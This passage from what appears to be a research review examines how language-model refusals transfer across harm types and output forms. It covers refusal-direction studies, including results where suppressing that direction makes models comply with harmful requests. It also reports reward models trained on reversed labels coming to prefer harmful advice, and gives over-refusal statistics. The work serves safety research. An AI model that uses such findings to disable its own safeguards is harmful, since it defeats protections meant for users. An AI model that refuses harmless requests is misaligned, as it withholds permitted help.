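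They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on example answers about direct harm, social bias, or both. The bias questions asked the model to pick out a person based on a stereotype. A third test covered robot safety, which was absent from all the training data. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused, except in the last row, which shows the share of harmless requests refused.

| Test | Answer form | Untrained | Direct harm only | Bias only | Both |
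|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Text | 78.0% | 89.8% | 81.5% | 92.9% |
| Direct harm | Location | 9.7% | 93.5% | 78.5% | 96.5% |
| Bias | Text | 88.8% | 92.1% | 83.2% | 93.0% |
| Bias | Location | 15.0% | 73.4% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| Robot safety | Text | 45.7% | 89.0% | 53.0% | 79.9% |
| Robot safety | Location | 4.9% | 82.9% | 25.6% | 68.9% |
| Harmless requests (MOSSBench) | Text | 15.3% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 24.7% |

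For locations, training on direct harm alone raised refusal of bias requests from 15.0 to 73.4 per cent, which was 75 per cent of the gain from training on both. Training on bias alone raised refusal of direct harm from 9.7 to 78.5 per cent, which was 79 per cent of the corresponding gain. For written answers, the baseline was already high, and transfer added only three or four points.

Refusals can transfer much better from one harm type than from another, as the robot safety results show. Training on direct-harm data raised the refusal rate for location requests in that domain to 82.9 per cent, while training on bias data raised it only to 25.6 per cent. The rate was lower with both datasets (68.9 per cent) than with direct-harm data alone, but each mixture had one training run and the test has only 164 requests.

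The model trained on both kinds of data also refused more consistently for some targets than for others. It refused 97.2 per cent of robot-safety location requests when the target was a person, but 59.0 per cent when the target was the robot and 64.0 per cent when it was property. The untrained model refused no more than 6 per cent in any of these groups, so the differences emerged during training.

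For every mixture in the table, over-refusal was at most 4.0 per cent on harmless location requests in the two trained subjects. It rose by 9 to 11 points on MOSSBench, which consists of harmless requests that seem risky. Checking for over-refusal is essential because a model can refuse harmful requests reliably while also refusing many harmless ones. A model trained on another mixture, with no harmless examples at the edge of either subject, refused every harmful location request about robot safety, the best held-out score of all, but it also refused every harmless location request about bias and 91.3 per cent of MOSSBench.

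The combined mixture had 120 refusals, the direct-harm mixture 70 and the bias mixture 50. Part of the gap between the single-subject models and the combined one may therefore come from the single-subject models having fewer refusals to train on.

Refusals carried over less well between answer forms than between harm types. When Shayegani and colleagues removed all safety examples that asked for a location, refusal of location requests fell to 1.8 per cent for direct harm, 0.0 for bias and 3.0 for robot safety, each lower than the untrained model's rate. The 20 refusals left in that mixture were still enough to raise written refusals of direct harm from 78.0 to 86.5 per cent. The mixture also had 1,548 ordinary examples of marking locations, which may have taught the model to comply whenever a request took that form. A model trained on data that covers a harm type well can therefore still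 comply when the same request asks for another kind of output.

### Held-out subjects for reward models and classifiers

For reward models, the closest evidence is about how a bad preference spreads. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful answer labelled as better. They then tested it on seven other subjects, such as law, careers and home safety. Before this training, the model never preferred the harmful advice in these tests.

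The model preferred harmful advice on the other seven subjects 86.0 per cent of the time after training on medical pairs and 97.3 per cent of the time after training on financial pairs. A control model was trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label marked the more polite one. It preferred harmful advice in about 8 per cent of comparisons on other subjects, so the content of the labels caused most of the change.

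The effect was weaker on questions further from the training data. On eight open-ended questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, preference for harmful answers was only 16.9 per cent after medical training and 36.9 per cent after financial training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety section fell from 96.3 per cent to 85.3 per cent after medical training and 89.8 per cent after financial training. These drops were modest given that the model had come to favour bad advice on almost every subject.

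A preference learned in one subject can therefore change a reward model's scores in others. This doesn't establish that correct labels generalise equally well, or that refusals do. The original model already separated sound advice from harmful advice in all eight subjects, and the new labels may only have reversed that distinction. Generalising to a harm that the model doesn't yet recognise would be harder.

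Another side effect of narrow training was a smaller average score gap between sound and harmful advice, which fell from 37.1 to 3.0 even in the politeness control. If the KL coefficient stayed the same, training a policy on that reward would push it much less strongly away from harmful advice.

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying Llama model with DPO on the same reversed pairs. Its preference for harmful advice rose from 24.8 per cent to between 66.8 and 71.2 per cent, a smaller shift than in the reward model. The comparison is rough because they measured the language model by the probability it gave each answer and the reward model by the score it gave, but it is still a reason not to assume that coverage gaps found under DPO will be the same size in a reward model.

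A classifier of harmful prompts gives a cleaner held-out result, although it doesn't score answers. The 2026 paper *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports a test in which four randomly chosen topics were removed from the training data. Accuracy on three of the topics was about as good as with full training, but on copyright violations it fell to 62.2 per cent. A request to reproduce a protected text may share few features with requests for violence or fraud. Del Pinal and colleagues left copyright out of their own tests because even their broadly trained models did badly on it, probably for lack of good training examples.

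### Refusal rates in released models

Released models have had far more safety training than these experimental ones. When Kumar and colleagues applied standard DPO to the ordinary versions of their three models, which still had their built-in refusals, at most 6.7 per cent of answers on any of the three test sets were harmful, with all harm types combined.

Shayegani and colleagues report separate rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May:

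| Model | Answer form | Direct harm refused | Bias refused | Robot safety refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text | 93.6% | 88.9% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Location | 74.1% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Text | 56.8% | 73.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Location | 7.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

Claude's written refusals are fairly even across the three subjects, while Gemini's range from 27.4 to 73.4 per cent. The researchers switched off both models' step-by-step reasoning and worded the direct-harm requests so that the danger was clear only in combination with the image. Blunter requests might produce higher refusal rates. Yuan and colleagues divide OpenAI's results for GPT-5 into four broad categories, which are too coarse to reveal a weakness on a single rare harm.

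*aiXamine* (2026) compares many models across finer categories. The gap between categories averaged 16.8 points on its safety-alignment tests, while the gap between attack styles averaged 47.0 points on its jailbreak tests. The paper interprets this unevenness as a form of overfitting to the harms and attacks that developers trained against. This is plausible and fits the held-out experiments, but scores alone can't show whether a model does worse on a category because training covered it thinly or because it is harder to recognise.

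## Does a model refuse different harms by one mechanism or several?

In the held-out experiments, training a model to refuse one harm also made it refuse harms missing from its safety data. A shared mechanism would explain this. If refusals of harassment and of chemical-weapons requests depend on the same internal step, examples about harassment can strengthen both. But a jailbreak or later training that damaged that step would also weaken refusals of every harm. If the mechanisms were separate, damage to one would not weaken refusals of other harms, but each harm type would need its own training data.

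### The single-direction claim

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that there is such a common step. Their method compares average hidden states:

$$d = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{refused}}$ is the average hidden state over harmful prompts that the model refuses, and $\mu_{\text{answered}}$ is the average over harmless prompts that it answers. Their difference $d$ is a direction in the space of hidden states. Suppressing this direction made models comply with harmful requests, and amplifying it made them refuse harmless ones.

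Later experiments reproduced the effect. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, suppressed the direction in Llama 3.1 8B, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 68 to 20 per cent. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, did the same in Ai2's OLMo 3. Refusals fell from 25 per cent to zero, while the model's score on moral judgements fell only from 75 to 73 per cent.

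These results show that refusals have a step in common, but the steps before it may differ. A model could detect slurs and malware in quite different ways and still refuse both through the same final step.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concern harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others concern requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, or ask for something a text model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers concluded that refusal has no single universal direction.

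The figures for harm types alone are much higher:

| | Hate speech | Help with crimes | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.92 | – | – | – |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Unqualified advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | – |
| Incomplete requests | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

Part of this similarity comes from the method, because ten of the 11 directions are calculated by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. Even if the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts lay at equal distances from a common centre in perpendicular directions, the two refusal directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The values for incomplete requests are therefore weak evidence of anything shared. The values for the four harm types are well above 0.5, but below the 0.98 or so that Joad and colleagues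 got by recomputing one category's direction from different prompts, so the harm types do differ somewhat.

#### Strengthening a direction

Despite these differences, strengthening any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. At the highest strength, it refused 92 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of harmless ones, depending on the direction. Two other models behaved similarly, except that the effects were weaker for incomplete requests. Joad and colleagues compare this shared effect to a single control knob.

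The directions look most alike at full strength, because differences between them can't show when the model refuses everything. At a medium strength, Gemma refused at least 91 per cent of harmful prompts with every direction, but over-refusal ranged from 38 per cent with three of the directions unrelated to harm to 82 per cent with the one for unqualified advice. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had almost the same over-refusal rates, 65 and 66 per cent.

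The choice of direction also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. When the researchers strengthened the direction for incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it couldn't understand the question. With the direction for help with crimes, 88 per cent of Gemma's refusals cited safety or ethics.

Suppressing directions gave less uniform results. Gemma had originally refused all the test prompts in the four harm categories in the table. After Joad and colleagues suppressed a general safety direction, it refused at most 6 per cent of them, but it still refused 34 to 45 per cent of the requests that were incomplete, indeterminate or beyond its abilities. Suppressing any one of the 11 directions computed from a single kind of refusal removed no more than about 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals. A fault specific to one harm type may therefore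 leave other refusals intact, whereas a fault in the part they share would affect them all.

#### A shared core with specialised features

To explain these results, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split hidden states into simpler features. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. In a middle layer, the top 1,000 features for hate speech and the top 1,000 for help with crimes had 951 in common. Two random lists of 1,000 drawn from the autoencoder's 16,384 features would share about 61.

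They describe a core of features that all kinds of refusal use, plus a long tail of specialised ones. The specialised features include some for targeted abuse, anonymous threats and requests to facilitate crimes. On this account, each direction is a different mixture of largely the same features, so strengthening any direction also strengthens the core.

The overlap probably overstates the size of the core. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The same feature can also have different meanings in different data. GPT-4 labelled one feature as requests for missing or external content in the combined data, but when the researchers looked only at crime prompts, it appeared to concern malware and the publication of private details.

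### What remains when the shared part is removed

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the two parts directly. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 harm categories, matching a harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same form. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. The average difference in hidden states gives a harm direction $v_c$ for each category, and pairs from all the categories together give a general harm direction. If $\hat v_g$ is the general direction scaled to length 1, the part specific to the category is

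$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

For example, if the general direction is $(1, 0)$ and the category's direction is $(3, 1)$, the specific part is $(0, 1)$.

The researchers added each specific part to the hidden states of harmless prompts in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and, in a separate test, checked whether the model refused it.

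| Category | Effect of the specific part on judging a harmless prompt harmful |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence; adult content | Largest in all three models |
| Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation | Smaller increase |
| Malware; economic harm; fraud; political campaigning; financial advice | Weak or close to none |

The three models ranked the categories very similarly, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. For malware and fraud, what remains after removing general harm seems mostly to describe the topic. The models may therefore rely more on the shared signal to recognize these harms than to recognize hate speech. This difference resembles the gap between offensive and dangerous requests in the small reward models trained on HH-RLHF, but neither experiment shows that the two have the same cause.

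The effect on refusals was less consistent between models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. A strong signal of harm doesn't guarantee a refusal. In Qwen, the part specific to hate raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0 per cent of prompts, while the part specific to illegal activity raised judgements of harm by just 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1 per cent.

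Each specific part is perpendicular to general harm in the layer where Park and colleagues added it, but in later layers most of them moved the hidden state towards general harm more than random directions did. This suggests that several specific parts feed into a shared representation of harm. The experiment can't show how much each one contributes to ordinary refusals, because the researchers scaled all the specific parts to the same length, which exaggerates the small ones.

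#### Predicting refusals from hidden states

Probes can also predict a refusal before the model starts to answer. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in seven models with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996, using only the hidden state at the end of the prompt. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random prompt the model refuses higher than a random one it answers, so 0.5 is chance.

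The test prompts were half harmful and half harmless, so differences in wording may explain some of this success. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examined a harm score computed from hidden states in 15 models. Among harmful prompts, the score had a median AUROC of 0.71 for separating those a model refused from those it answered. A word-frequency classifier with no access to the model reached 0.62. When the researchers compared only prompts that other models refused equally often, the hidden-state score's AUROC fell to 0.59.

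### Producing, recognising and refusing harm

A model's response to a harmful request can involve the abilities to recognise the harm, to refuse, and to produce the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the ability to produce harmful answers by looking for individual weights that support it but matter little for ordinary tasks, then setting them to zero.

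Removing only 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, sharply reduced harmful answers under every jailbreak in the main tests. It also reduced them by 32 to 99 per cent under five further kinds of attack. Most other abilities remained largely intact. Instruction following declined most, partly because the altered models refused harmless questions about finance more often.

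The weights that the researchers identified from one harm type also helped the model produce other types of harmful content. To test this fairly, they excluded prompts that belonged to both types, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Removing the malware weights still substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost every other pair of types gave a similar result. The weights for malware overlapped considerably with those for physical harm, but both sets hardly overlapped with the weights for answering trivia questions.

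This sharing applies to what a model does once refusals fail. The altered models often went back to refusing, but harmful answers also fell when the researchers had disabled refusals. The output was then often incoherent. A jailbreak that gets past refusals may therefore give access to a single ability shared across many types of harm, whether or not the refusals share a mechanism.

#### The effect of alignment training

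The weights behind harmful answers are easier to separate from ordinary abilities in models that have had alignment training. Orgad and colleagues removed more and more weights and tracked both harmful answers and accuracy on trivia. The two generally fell together in pretrained models, but in aligned models harmful answers fell steeply with little loss of accuracy.

In OLMo 3's checkpoints after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, removing the weights worked mainly by making the model refuse, and most of the effect disappeared once the researchers disabled refusals. From the DPO stage onwards, removing them also impaired the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit alignment training, showed no such separation once refusals were disabled. The researchers acknowledge that without a controlled experiment they can't fully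 separate the effect of alignment from that of additional training in general.

#### Recognising harm without refusing it

Orgad and colleagues repeated the procedure for refusing, detecting harm and explaining it. Each of these abilities, and the ability to write harmful answers, relied on a largely separate set of weights. A model that could no longer write harmful answers could still explain why a request was dangerous, although the researchers first had to stop it from refusing to discuss the subject. Some further training on harmful examples restored most of the lost ability, so the model still had the underlying knowledge.

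A model can likewise recognise harm equally well in two settings but refuse in only one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found this in a multilingual model. The model's directions for detecting harm were nearly the same across languages, with cosine similarities of about 0.90 between English and Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The change in hidden state that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to these directions (cosine similarity of at most 0.10) and arose mainly in later layers. If the same holds across harm types, a probe could detect a rare harm perfectly even if the model did not refuse it.

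Researchers disagree somewhat about where the refusal step comes from. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo 3's final refusal direction with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155. He concludes that post-training largely builds the step from scratch. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models already refused fairly often, and refusal directions from instruction-tuned models also worked in them. Both findings could be true if pretrained models refuse in a different way but still respond to the direction found after post-training.

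The trigger for that step also varies between model families. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusals in OLMo 3 depend on a narrow signal of harm and hardly at all on the broader moral distinctions the model uses to judge right and wrong. Llama's refusals did depend on broader moral content. The main causal test used one model and 42 pairs of requests, so the contrast between families is tentative. If it holds, a harm that doesn't resemble typical harmful requests could go undetected in one model but not in another.

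### Refusals for other reasons

Over-refusals seem to have more varied causes than refusals of harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas into French or classifying the sentiment of a violent sentence. The direction they computed for the model's over-refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests in a middle layer, and it differed from task to task. Joad and colleagues found an even lower similarity in Gemma, about 0.10, between the directions for harmless and harmful prompts that the model refused.

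This matters for attempts to reduce over-refusal. Suppressing the shared direction in Llama reduced refusals of harmful requests more than it reduced over-refusals. Tailoring the adjustment to each task eliminated the over-refusals and preserved more of the correct refusals. However, the comparison between the two kinds of refusal is uneven. The over-refusals came from four tasks, while the harmful prompts were either direct requests or requests to rephrase harmful text, so the correct refusals had less opportunity to vary by task.

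*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled the wording more carefully, using 213 sets of four prompts, each set sharing a topic and form. In a typical set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model should decline for lack of knowledge, and another for a real person's private number, which it should decline for safety. The model should answer the other two, which are similar questions.

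In six models, the directions for safety refusals and for refusals due to lack of knowledge were similar but not interchangeable. Their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, but a probe trained on the latter was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals. Features specific to each kind appeared mainly in later layers, so Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. They kept only prompts that all six models handled correctly, so the result may not extend to borderline cases.

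### What this says about reward models

The evidence favours a largely shared refusal step that different types of harm activate with varying strength. This fits the partial transfer in the held-out experiments. A model with a shared step can still fail to refuse some harmful requests, because the step isn't activated when the model doesn't detect the harm.

These findings all concern policies and don't show how the reward models behind them work. Tanwar and Atanasova found that helpfulness and harmlessness share neurons in small reward models, but a policy trained with such a reward model wouldn't necessarily have the same overlap. Ordinary RLHF trains the policy using only each answer's final score, so separate reward outputs can change the policy's refusals only by changing that score. Two reward models whose final scores match on every answer would train the same policy, even if one had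 a single output and the other had 19.

A shared refusal step in a policy also doesn't imply that its reward model had a single score, because much of the sharing could come from the starting model or from supervised examples. OLMo 3's DPO stage had no separate reward model, yet during that stage the weights for harmful answers became separable from ordinary abilities even without refusals. To isolate the reward model's influence, an experimenter would have to train copies of one policy against different reward models and compare the copies' refusal directions for each harm type.

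A policy's refusal directions come from hidden states at or near the end of the prompt, before the policy has written any answer, whereas a reward model scores the complete answer, which already contains any refusal. A refusal direction in a reward model could therefore represent only the wording of refusals, even if the policy trained with it develops a real signal of harm.
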